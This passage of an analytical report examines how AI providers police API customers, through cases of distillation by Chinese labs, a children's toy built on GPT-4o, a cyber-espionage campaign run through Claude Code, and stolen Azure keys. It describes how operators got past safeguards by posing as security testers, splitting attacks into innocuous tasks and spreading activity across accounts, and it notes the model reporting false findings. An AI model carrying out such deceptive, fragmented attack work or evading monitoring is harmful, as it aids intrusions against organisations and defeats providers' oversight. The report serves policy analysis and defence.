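The totals cover periods too different in length for a simple ranking. DeepSeek's total is about half of Moonshot's, but it averages over 860,000 exchanges a day, compared with about 250,000 for Moonshot. The number of accounts is also a poor measure of scale. Anthropic traced more than 400,000 requests to over 1,500 Xiaomi accounts, while one Zhipu operation made over three million exchanges in ten days with 273 accounts.

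The two counts for Alibaba suggest that the traffic grew. If the June letter included all traffic up to 5 June, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges came in the following eight weeks. That is about 2.2 million a day, more than three times the earlier rate. Anthropic may also have traced more of the spring traffic to Alibaba after it wrote the letter. In either case, the bans do not seem to have stopped the company for long. When Anthropic shut down a group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group.

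Not every exchange becomes a training example. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. In ten days, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's, so people in China were using Claude without knowing it. Anthropic received confidential material from these users, including code and working passwords from major Chinese companies. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

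### The replies and the strength of the evidence

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly to the February accusations when TechInformed reported them. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the June letter in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, an article for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called the allegations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" behind Anthropic.

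American agencies joined the dispute on 8 September, when the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused six companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024 (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). The six included StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. The next day China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

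The ministry is right that distillation is legitimate in itself, and Anthropic agrees. Anthropic complains that the companies used false identities and broke its terms of service, and a general defence of distillation does not address that complaint. Anthropic says it identified the companies through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says other firms had seen some of the same actors.

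Outsiders cannot inspect those records, and Anthropic has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. But several accusers in different positions have reached similar findings. Helen Toner (2026), a researcher who sat on OpenAI's board until 2023, told the Senate in April that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies using distillation to extract American models' capabilities. There is good evidence that distillation happened on a large scale, but how much it improved Qwen or Kimi is much less clear, because measuring that would require comparing each model with a version trained without Claude's answers.

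### Why safeguards may not carry over

Many of a provider's safeguards stay with the provider when someone copies its model's answers, even a million of them. These include the classifiers that check requests, the staff who investigate suspicious accounts and the power to block a customer.

Claude is also trained to refuse some requests, and a student model could in principle learn those refusals from examples. But a developer collecting solutions to programming problems will save few refusals and has good reason to delete those, so the student learns to solve problems without seeing many refusals. Its developer can choose to add safeguards, but anyone who downloads an open-weight version can remove them.

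Anthropic reports that, in its own research, a distilled model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the copied exchanges contain little about either subject. This is plausible because general reasoning helps with most tasks, but Anthropic hasn't published enough detail for others to judge the size of the effect. Anthropic also says that illicitly distilled models are "unlikely" to retain safeguards, which is a prediction about these models as a group and not the result of testing each one.

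White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has raised a different concern about safeguards. In a memo covered by Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he warned that distillation could remove protections meant to keep a model's output "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". In a related example from Anthropic's records, DeepSeek had Claude write alternative answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from subjects that China censors.

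### Models that no provider can withdraw

An API block is effective only if the customer has no alternative. Alibaba released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu also publish models. A developer who has downloaded one can keep using it whatever OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese company that released it later decides.

Outsiders can also improve these models. Jin and colleagues examined 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models on a public leaderboard, including 1,792 that outsiders had modified. At every size, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals on standard tests, and small models gained the most. An open model's abilities at release are therefore the minimum to expect from it.

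Chinese founders did well despite the restrictions, probably with help from both American and domestic models. In *AI as "Co-founder"*, Cai, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared over 166,000 small areas of China, using patents from the 2010s to identify those with AI expertise. After ChatGPT's release, areas with expertise gained about five more new firms a quarter than other areas in the same city. These extra firms made up 6 per cent of all new Chinese firms, and the increase was entirely among small firms. The study runs to the end of 2024 but does not compare the periods before and after OpenAI's block, so it does not show how many firms the block prevented.

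American developers use the Chinese models as well. Jin and colleagues counted forks of the GitHub projects that accompany major open models, including Qwen and DeepSeek. Programmers in China and the United States took up new releases at similar rates at first, but growth levelled off sooner in the United States. These counts are rough because Jin and colleagues located programmers by the same hour-of-day method.

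American companies' use of Chinese models is harder to measure. Jin and colleagues found that American patents rarely mention Qwen or DeepSeek, although researchers at American companies refer to Chinese models in their papers. They suggest that legal review and procurement concerns make firms reluctant to name these models in patents. If so, patents understate how much firms rely on them.

Running a Chinese model on an American company's own computers does not in itself send data to China. But the company depends on a foreign developer for improvements and may have trouble finding hidden flaws. If the company previously used an American provider, that provider would no longer see its requests.

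### Does restriction buy time or build rivals?

The best open-weight models are Chinese, so their lag behind the leading American models is a fair measure of how far open models trail closed ones. Just Security puts the average lag since 2023 at about seven months. DeepSeek's estimate for its V4 model is three to six months, according to Lawfare. The seven-month figure is probably safer to use, because it covers several years and does not depend on a company's assessment of its own product.

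A developer who only wants to build an application can wait the seven months for an open model to catch up. They will lose business in the meantime but may then pay much less. If the price of a given level of performance falls 13-fold a year, as Roodman estimated, it drops by more than three quarters in seven months.

The argument for restriction is that seven months gives software makers and governments time to prepare for a dangerous ability, as Pilz and colleagues recommend. Some evidence from 2026 supports this. Zhipu tried to copy the cyber skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model, but gave up because of its safeguards. It turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading one, whose safeguards its staff considered weaker. Anthropic saw no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it did not offer to the general public.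 Chinese laboratories also went to great lengths to obtain Claude's answers, presumably because they expected to progress more slowly without them.

But the seven-month lag developed while distillation was going on, so it doesn't indicate how much longer the lag would be if providers stopped distillation. Access to chips may matter more than access to APIs. Lawfare reports that DeepSeek delayed V4 after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and eventually went back to Nvidia's.

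The opposing view is that closing APIs helps create the competitors it is meant to hold back. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, predicted in 2024 that OpenAI's withdrawal would speed up the domestic industry. Chinese providers rushed to recruit developers who had used its API, and every customer who moved brought them revenue and practical experience. But China had already been promoting technological self-reliance and open-source software for years, and its companies had strong reasons to build their own models even with full access to OpenAI's. The block probably helped them but is unlikely to have been decisive.

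These arguments apply to different customers. A start-up that summarises restaurant reviews adds almost no risk by using GPT-4, and turning it away gives a rival a customer. A laboratory that collects millions of GPT-4's answers to train a competing model can spread GPT-4's abilities to people who are outside any American provider's oversight. Bans on whole countries treat both customers alike. Identity checks, limits on bulk use and stronger protection for the most dangerous abilities target the laboratory better, although they cost more and also inconvenience honest customers.

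Banning accounts can leave a provider less able to monitor risky requests. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where it is unavailable. Some of their work could have made viruses more dangerous. The operator returned within days and changed the platform to send biology requests that Claude would normally reject to more permissive models, where Anthropic could neither block nor read them.

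## The Kumma talking bear, 2025: who answers for a product built on someone else's model

FoloToy, a toymaker in Singapore, used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to let a $99 teddy bear called Kumma hold conversations. OpenAI's rules let developers build products for children, so FoloToy had no need to hide what it was making, unlike the Chinese laboratories that used false accounts to copy Claude's answers. In November 2025 an American consumer group found that the bear would talk about sex and explain where to find knives. Nothing suggests that FoloToy wanted this, so the case differs from deliberate misuse. The dispute is over whether OpenAI, which ran the model, or FoloToy, which sold the toy, should have made sure the bear was safe.

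### What PIRG's testers heard

The US PIRG Education Fund released its 40th annual report on toy safety, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), on 13 November 2025. It describes tests of four toys with chatbots inside: Kumma, the robots Miko 3 and Robot MINI, and a rocket called Grok, which is unrelated to xAI's chatbot of that name. Companies market such toys for ages 3 to 12. Some of the four discussed explicit sexual topics at length or told testers where a child could find matches or knives, and two discouraged testers from ending the conversation.

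PIRG called Kumma "particularly sexually explicit", according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. The bear also brought up sexual ideas that the testers had not mentioned. The adult testers conceded that a child was unlikely to use the same vocabulary or ask the same follow-up questions, according to a CNN story carried by the Canadian channel CP24 (2025), so their results don't indicate how often a child would have heard such things. The bear's answers about dangerous objects are easier to imagine in a real home, because a four-year-old might well ask where the matches are.

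Other testers found similar problems in other toys. In *AI Toys* (2026), the American children's media group Common Sense Media assessed the risks of Miko 3, Grem and Bondu, using accounts set to ages 6 to 13. The group judged 27 per cent of the toys' output inappropriate for children, although the toys had safeguards.

### Suspension, audit and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within a day of PIRG's report. In a statement that PIRG published on 14 November, OpenAI confirmed that it had "suspended this developer for violating our policies". FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and announced a company-wide safety audit, Futurism reported.

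FoloToy resumed sales on 24 November (25 November in Singapore) after what it called "a full week of rigorous review". R.J. Cross, a co-author of the PIRG report, told Futurism that a week seemed short. FoloToy's *Building AI Toys for Families* says the company tightened the limits on topics and sent new safeguards to its toys through its cloud system. It also says the company chose to pause sales and that no regulator required it to. However, OpenAI had just cut off FoloToy's access to the model Kumma used.

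Kumma later improved. PIRG reported on 12 December that the bear no longer taught children to light matches or discussed sexual fetishes, according to the Ars Technica article *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. When PIRG tested seven toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

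The reason the bear improved is less clear, because nobody outside the company seems to know which model it used after it went back on sale. Gizmodo found that FoloToy's website still named GPT-4o. Futurism found the newer GPT-5.1 among the options in FoloToy's online portal and inferred that OpenAI had restored the company's access. But Must Share News' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reported that the website now named Coze, a chatbot service from TikTok's owner, ByteDance.

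In March 2026 FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1, while OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access remained revoked. In *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, Landymore suggests three explanations: FoloToy had opened another account under a different name, was using one of OpenAI's open-weight models, or was not telling the truth about its product. The better behaviour might come from FoloToy's new safeguards, a different model, or both.

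### What each party can see

When a child asks a talking bear where the matches are, the bear typically records the question and sends it to the toymaker's servers, where software turns the speech into text. The software adds standing instructions, such as "you are a friendly bear talking to a young child", and sends everything to the model provider. The answer returns by the same route, and the toymaker can check it before a synthetic voice reads it aloud.

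| | Can see | Cannot see | Can do about toys already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests, answers and the account that sent them | The toy, its packaging and who is speaking | Block the account |
| Toymaker | The toy, its instructions and its filters | The model's parameters and training data | Change the instructions, filters or model; refund buyers |
| Family | The toy and whatever they hear it say | The model, the safeguards and how anyone tested them | Switch it off or ask for a refund |

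The provider can often tell from the standing instructions that a product is for children. It could use software to detect such instructions and apply stricter limits to those accounts. Without such instructions, a question about contraception from a 30-year-old looks the same as one from a child repeating a word from the playground.

Families have the least information. In a January 2026 letter to toy companies, Fairplay (2026), an American group that campaigns against marketing to children, complained that buyers learn too little about which model a toy uses, how the company tested it and what happens to the data it collects. Without that information, even a careful parent cannot compare the safeguards of two bears in a shop.

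### Stricter rules for chatbots than for toys

OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets the minimum age at 18. But OpenAI lets developers build products for young children, as long as they don't use its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". An eight-year-old who is too young to use ChatGPT may therefore talk to the model behind it through a toy bear. OpenAI has said that toymakers using its models are responsible for keeping minors safe and away from age-inappropriate content.

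ChatGPT has to answer adults on almost any subject, whereas a toymaker can restrict a bear to stories and spelling games and check every answer before the bear speaks. The lower age limit makes sense if the toymaker has done this work. OpenAI used to check by reviewing each product built on GPT-3 before launch, but it ended those reviews in 2022.

Google's stricter rule forbids developers from using its Gemini API in products for under-18s, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. PIRG still found at least five toys whose sellers claimed they used Gemini. Some of those claims may be false, since a famous model's name helps sell a toy, but a ban has little effect if the provider doesn't find out who is breaking it.

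In March 2026 PIRG published a test of how closely providers check developers. Its researchers applied for developer accounts under the name "PIRG AI Toy Inc." OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the researchers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* identifies the three as OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's, so Anthropic's question did not stop the researchers from building the bear there.

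The test covers only sign-up. OpenAI replied that its rules apply to every API developer and that it runs classifiers to help prevent harm to minors. Those checks might have caught a real toy after sign-up, but they did not prevent the Kumma case. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after PIRG published its findings.

### Provider or developer?

Toymakers are better placed than OpenAI to know their product, because they choose the model, write the instructions, set the recommended age and can test the finished toy. If FoloToy's safeguards caused Kumma's improvement, it also suggests that a developer can fix serious faults without rebuilding the model. OpenAI would find it hard to test every toy, tutor and storybook that uses its API, and a developer that could leave safety to its supplier would have less reason to be careful.

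But some developers do the work badly. In PIRG's 2026 tests, a panda from GoLabs and a bunny from Alilo both talked explicitly about sex and suggested places to look for knives. The Alilo toy gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row, even though the company had announced a "rigorous and detailed" review in December 2025. The two toys' filters also became less reliable as conversations went on, so a toymaker that tests only short exchanges could easily miss the problem.

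Rare failures are hard for a small company to find. Suppose, with invented figures, that a toy gives one unacceptable answer in every 1,000. A toymaker that tests 200 exchanges before launch has an 82 per cent chance of seeing none. If it sells 10,000 toys and each gives 50 answers a day, children will hear about 500 unacceptable answers daily. A model provider that serves many toymakers can look for such failures across all their traffic, and it knows more about how its model behaves than any toymaker does.

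This is a strong reason to give providers some of the duty. Cross also argues that companies which have not released child-safe versions of their own chatbots should not let "anyone with a credit card" build children's products on the same technology. At a minimum, she expects a provider to keep a list of developers who say they are making products for children. The list would cost little, and the provider could use it to decide where to apply stricter classifiers. A dishonest developer could leave itself off the list, but the provider would then have a clear reason to suspend it.

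If providers were liable for every toy, they might refuse all children's products, including well-made ones, and toymakers could switch to open-weight models, whose developers can't see how they are being used. A more workable division would make the provider responsible for finding out which accounts serve children, testing its model for that use and monitoring those accounts more closely, while the toymaker would be responsible for the finished toy. The toymaker would also have to tell buyers which model it uses, so that parents can find out what both companies have done to make the toy safe.

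### Laws on AI toys

California has temporarily banned the toys instead of dividing responsibility for them. SB 867, which the governor approved on 10 September 2026, forbids anyone to make or sell a toy that includes a companion chatbot from 1 January 2027 until 2031. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, wants time to work out safety standards, according to his office's *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*. The bill passed the Senate unanimously and the Assembly by 74 votes to 1.

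The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or made for play by children under 16. Marketing alone is enough, which matters because many Amazon sellers advertise a toy for three-year-olds but list its age range as 16 to 18. A companion chatbot must be able to sustain a relationship over several interactions, so a maker might argue that the ban doesn't cover a bear with no memory of earlier conversations.

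The ban applies to makers and sellers of toys and does not mention the companies that supply models. It builds on SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots. That law requires "operators" to disclose that a chatbot is artificial when users could mistake it for a person, and to take further steps for users they know to be minors. An operator is whoever makes the chatbot platform available to a user in California. In a case like Kumma's, that seems to describe FoloToy better than OpenAI, although a court could disagree. Covering sellers helps when the manufacturer is overseas, because California can act more easily against a local shop.

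Federal proposals come closer to covering the model provider. The GUARD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would ban AI companies from providing AI companions to minors, according to Brookings, an American research institute. In March 2026 Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Tammy Duckworth asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate Mattel and other toy companies, according to *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children* (2026), from Duckworth's office. Mattel has a partnership with OpenAI, but the first resulting products are not for children under 13, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025).

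Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand (2026), urges action against any company that behaves unfairly or deceptively over AI in toys, which is broad enough to include a model provider. Brookings notes that the EU's AI Act bans voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children. That ban might well cover a bear that explains how to light a match.

### What a suspension can do after the sale

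Blocking an account works faster than an ordinary recall. If a toy contains lead paint, someone has to track down every owner and persuade them to return it. A talking bear that runs on a provider's API stops getting answers from that model as soon as the provider blocks the key, wherever the bear is. The threat of being blocked also gives a provider considerable influence over a small company, and FoloToy extended its withdrawal from one bear to its whole range around the time of OpenAI's decision.

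A model provider's influence over a developer lasts only while the developer needs that provider. FoloToy says its toys do not depend on any one company's model by default, and a toymaker whose software runs in the cloud can switch a bear to another provider's model without changing the toy itself. OpenAI can then no longer see or block the conversations. OpenAI did not disclose the terms of its suspension, so it is unclear whether the Kummas already sold stopped responding or began using another model.

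A suspension also does not inform the family. OpenAI would not normally know who had bought a Kumma, and it could not refund them or repair the bear's filters. Shops are better placed to identify buyers and refund them. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed two of the toys that PIRG had tested, according to ToyNews Online's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026). On 23 November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys, warn existing buyers and offer refunds. Amazon answered that it requires third-party sellers to obey the law, and eBay said that it continually reviews its policies.

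Providers could plan for this in their contracts. They could require toymakers to keep a way of reaching buyers, tell buyers when the model changes, and give each toy a simple mode with prewritten replies in case the provider cuts off access.

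## Espionage and stolen keys, 2024 to 2026: spies and criminals as API users

OpenAI could suspend FoloToy because it knew which account ran the company's toys. Spies and criminals try to hide that kind of information from providers. In 2025 a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state lied to Claude about its purpose and spread its work over many accounts. A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 resold access through keys stolen from companies, so its customers did not need their own accounts.

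### Claude Code and about thirty targets

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), describes attempts to break into roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most failed, but Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

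Human operators picked the targets. Claude examined the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in once an operator approved, and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. It also said there that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, often several per second.

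The 80 to 90 per cent figure seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people had to build the software that directed Claude, and that this was the hardest part. He thought the same attacks would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. The group used known methods and mostly free security tools, so Claude gave it extra labour more than new techniques.

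Claude also made mistakes. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check what it told them. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude is trained to refuse such work. The operators claimed to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences, and they divided the attacks into small tasks that looked ordinary. A model cannot confirm with the supposed client that it ordered a test.

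Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, described the response to the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) that December. An automated system detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack activity, and Anthropic staff began to investigate. Over the next ten days they banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Some accounts may therefore have stayed open for more than three weeks. Anthropic later improved its classifiers and shared technical traces of the attacks with other AI companies.

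### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic published no "indicators of compromise", such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. Reports on cyberattacks usually list these so that other organisations can search their records for the same intruder. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that defenders could do nothing with the report and that existing tools detected the techniques in it. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but said it was still unclear which tasks AI had sped up and how often people had to intervene.

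Others doubted that Claude had worked so well. Toby Murray pointed out that the attackers seemed to have got more reliable work from Claude Code than its ordinary users do, and that few of the intrusions had succeeded (*An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, 2025). Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could make models "jump through hoops that nobody else can" (TechRadar, *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that he was being played by people seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour established companies (The Stack, *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*).

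Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms and research laboratories that had information-sharing agreements. This helped those partners, but organisations without such agreements still could not check whether they had been victims. Graham cited three kinds of evidence for blaming China: the network that hid the group's location, the group's choice of targets, and its working hours, with breaks for lunch and Chinese national holidays. Working hours are easy to imitate. Klein told CyberScoop that he could not disclose all the evidence.

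Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would use Claude, a closely watched American model, when they had private ones, and suggested that they wanted people to notice. They may instead have thought Claude was better, as the Chinese laboratories that copied its answers evidently thought.

These objections weaken Anthropic's claim of a historic first more than its claim that the attacks took place. Anthropic itself reported Claude's errors and the need for human approval. Its incentives were mixed, because a report that its product helped hackers break into government agencies is embarrassing but also advertises the product's abilities. In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing indicators of compromise for some newer cases, which lets outsiders check those cases but not the 2025 campaign.

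### Storm-2139 and the stolen Azure keys

In late July 2024 Microsoft discovered that a network of people was using API keys stolen from its customers to make prohibited images through its Azure OpenAI Service. The keys belonged to several companies, including some in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the network made thousands of harmful images with OpenAI's DALL·E model, including intimate images of celebrities who had not consented.

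Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) divides the network into creators, who built the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them; and users, who made the images. Providers often offered several levels of service at different prices. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* describes a message to Microsoft's lawyers alleging that a group on Discord was selling Azure access for over $100. The sender also claimed that one service had more than 3,500 users. Neither figure is reliable, because the sender was trying to shift the blame onto that group.

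Three of the users in the complaint do not appear to have made anything prohibited. They may only have wanted to use a good model at someone else's expense, which suggests that some demand for stolen keys comes from people whom a provider's safeguards would not block.

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 and obtained an order to seize a website central to the operation. After the court unsealed the case in January, members of the network speculated about who the defendants were, blamed one another and published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. On 27 February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. Microsoft accuses the network of breaking laws on hacking, copyright, trademarks and racketeering.

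Microsoft had also identified people in Illinois and Florida, but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It said it was preparing to refer the case to US and foreign law enforcement.

These are allegations in a civil case. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of its actions up to June 2026, mentions seized domains in this case but no judgment or arrest. It records arrests or prison sentences in two other cases. Microsoft presented the members' reaction as evidence that lawsuits deter such groups. The members' messages show alarm, but they don't show how many members stopped or whether their customers found another supplier.

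### Why checking the customer does not stop a thief

Microsoft already restricted who could use the Azure OpenAI Service. Customers had to meet its eligibility criteria, give accurate names and contact details, and obtain separate approval for full control over the content filters. The companies whose keys were stolen could have met all these requirements honestly.

A provider checks a customer's identity when it approves them, but anyone who holds the customer's API key can use it. An Azure key contains 52 random characters, too many to guess realistically, but a thief can find a copy in carelessly published code. Microsoft then receives the thief's requests under the name of the victim, whose identity it has already verified.

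Stricter checks, such as those Anthropic later applied to Claude Mythos, keep out people who would apply under false names, but they also make an approved customer's key more valuable to steal. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, a Russian-speaking criminal stole keys from a company that supplied AI services, then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal wanted access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

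According to Anthropic, thieves can sell a stolen key, use it to run a model at the owner's expense, and disguise their activity as the owner's. A hacktivist (someone who hacks for a political cause) ran a campaign for a month using only stolen keys. Members of a criminal group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The thieves took these keys from Anthropic's customers and did not break into Anthropic's own systems.

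Some people who buy cheap access become victims too. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised discounted Claude access but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic login details and sold them to other resellers.

To limit the damage from theft, Microsoft advises customers to replace keys regularly and to use its sign-in system instead of keys for important work. A provider could also let customers limit what each key can do, so that a thief with the wholesaler's invoice key could not use it to make images. These measures take work, and small firms are likely to neglect them. When a provider blocks a stolen key, the owner's software stops working until someone installs a new key.

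### Looking for patterns across requests

A provider can still look for suspicious use of a valid key. Account-level monitoring tracks activity over time, whereas a request-level classifier evaluates each message separately. If the wholesaler's account has sent invoices every weekday for a year and suddenly requests thousands of pictures at night, the provider has reason to investigate even if each picture looks harmless.

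Microsoft's abuse monitoring for Azure OpenAI begins with classifiers that label harmful requests and answers. Other software then assesses how often a customer's requests are harmful and how serious they are. Authorised employees can review what the software flags, and if they confirm abuse, Microsoft emails the customer. A customer whose key was stolen may learn of the theft from that email. Except in severe or repeated cases, the customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem.

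The arithmetic of weak evidence explains why a long record can reveal more than a single message. Suppose, with invented figures, that one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and that attackers are twice as likely as honest customers to show each of several warning signs. If the signs are independent, then after n of them

odds of an attacker = (1 ÷ 9,999) × 2ⁿ.

One sign raises the probability that an account belongs to an attacker to about one in 5,000. Ten signs raise it to 9 per cent, and 15 signs raise it to 77 per cent. A provider that banned every account with ten signs would ban about ten honest customers for each attacker, so a person should review each account first. Real signs are less informative than in this calculation because they are not independent, and a professional security tester might show all 15 in an ordinary week.

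If an attacker spreads the 15 signs over 15 accounts, each account shows only one and again looks almost certainly honest. The espionage group similarly used many accounts for different parts of its attacks. Graham told Congress that such parts often look harmless separately but form a malicious pattern together. To see the pattern, a provider has to work out that the accounts belong to the same people, for example from shared payment details or nearly identical instructions.

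Stolen keys cause a different problem, because the thief's requests are mixed with the owner's. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report switched between keys in a way that blended in with normal traffic. Monitoring is easiest when the owner's use is regular, like the wholesaler's, and hardest when it keeps changing, as it does at a software company whose programmers often make new kinds of requests.

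Privacy also limits what a provider can monitor. Microsoft keeps Azure OpenAI requests and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, but some customers with sensitive data have permission to switch off this storage. A hospital may have good reasons to ask for that, but if someone stole its key, Microsoft would have much less evidence to help it notice or reconstruct the misuse.

Even good account-level monitoring takes time, because a pattern has to form before anyone can see it. Anthropic now also blocks some prohibited requests immediately on its most capable models and is developing ways to recognise long sequences of automated actions.

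### New abilities or faster work?

Two Anthropic reports from 2026 give a broader picture than either incident. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so 832 is not the total number of bans.

Of these users, 69 per cent used Claude to help develop attack tools, mostly malware. Only 6.5 per cent used it to move between computers inside a victim's network. About 80 per cent misused Claude Code, but risk scores were similar whether people used the API, the chat product or a coding agent.

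Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding up three components: the threat the user posed, Claude's contribution, and the actual or possible harm. Traditional risk formulas multiply their components, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Adding them keeps a case from scoring zero when, for example, someone has built working malware but investigators know of no victim. The drawback is that a high score means a case is worrying but does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

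The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from about 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues found more users asking for help inside networks they had already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. Technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The 2025 espionage group scored 100 even though it used about as many kinds of technique as dozens of medium-risk users. It differed from them in having software that let Claude carry out one stage after another.

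Anthropic's September 2026 report covers influence operations, surveillance, fraud, weapons and biological research, as well as cyberattacks and distillation. The table shows four of its cyber cases.

| Attackers | Targets | What they used Claude for |
|---|---|---|
| A group linked to Russian espionage | More than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Running attacks and altering malware that security software had detected |
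| A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | About 50 organisations | Searching for unknown software flaws around the clock |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group | Many companies, including a software provider with about 200 affected customers | Breaking in and collecting data, sometimes within hours |
| One French-speaking hacktivist | 42 organisations, at least 14 of them successfully | Attacking political organisations and building a search engine for stolen personal data |

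Anthropic concludes that the attacks were of familiar kinds, with no entirely new techniques, but that AI changed the resources they required. Attackers using familiar methods can still find flaws that defenders don't know to fix. The Chinese-speaking group found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in a single month, and the hacktivist exploited one that nobody had documented.

This gives some attackers a new ability and makes others only faster. A state agency that already employs skilled hackers finishes its work sooner and with fewer people. A lone hacktivist can now attack 42 organisations, which they could not have done before, even if an expert could have carried out each step ten years ago. The marginal risk may therefore be greater from people with modest resources than from the most advanced spies.

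The size of that gain is uncertain because nobody knows what these people would have done without Claude. Economists could compare Italian programmers who lost ChatGPT with French ones who kept it, but no similar comparison exists for the hackers. Some might have used another company's model, and free attack software now provides much of the structure the espionage group had to build itself.

Producing more material does not always cause more harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of those Anthropic identified attracted little visible interest. A Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which also used Claude for writing, reached a real audience because it had a radio station that people already listened to.

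In January 2026, Microsoft acted against RedVDS, a service that rented virtual computers to criminals. Its customers used generative AI to choose fraud targets and impersonate people, though Microsoft supplied none of the models. Microsoft attributes about $70 million in reported American losses since March 2025 to activity on the service. It does not estimate how much of this loss AI caused, and fraudsters could have stolen some of the money with ordinary emails.

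### What threat reports cannot count

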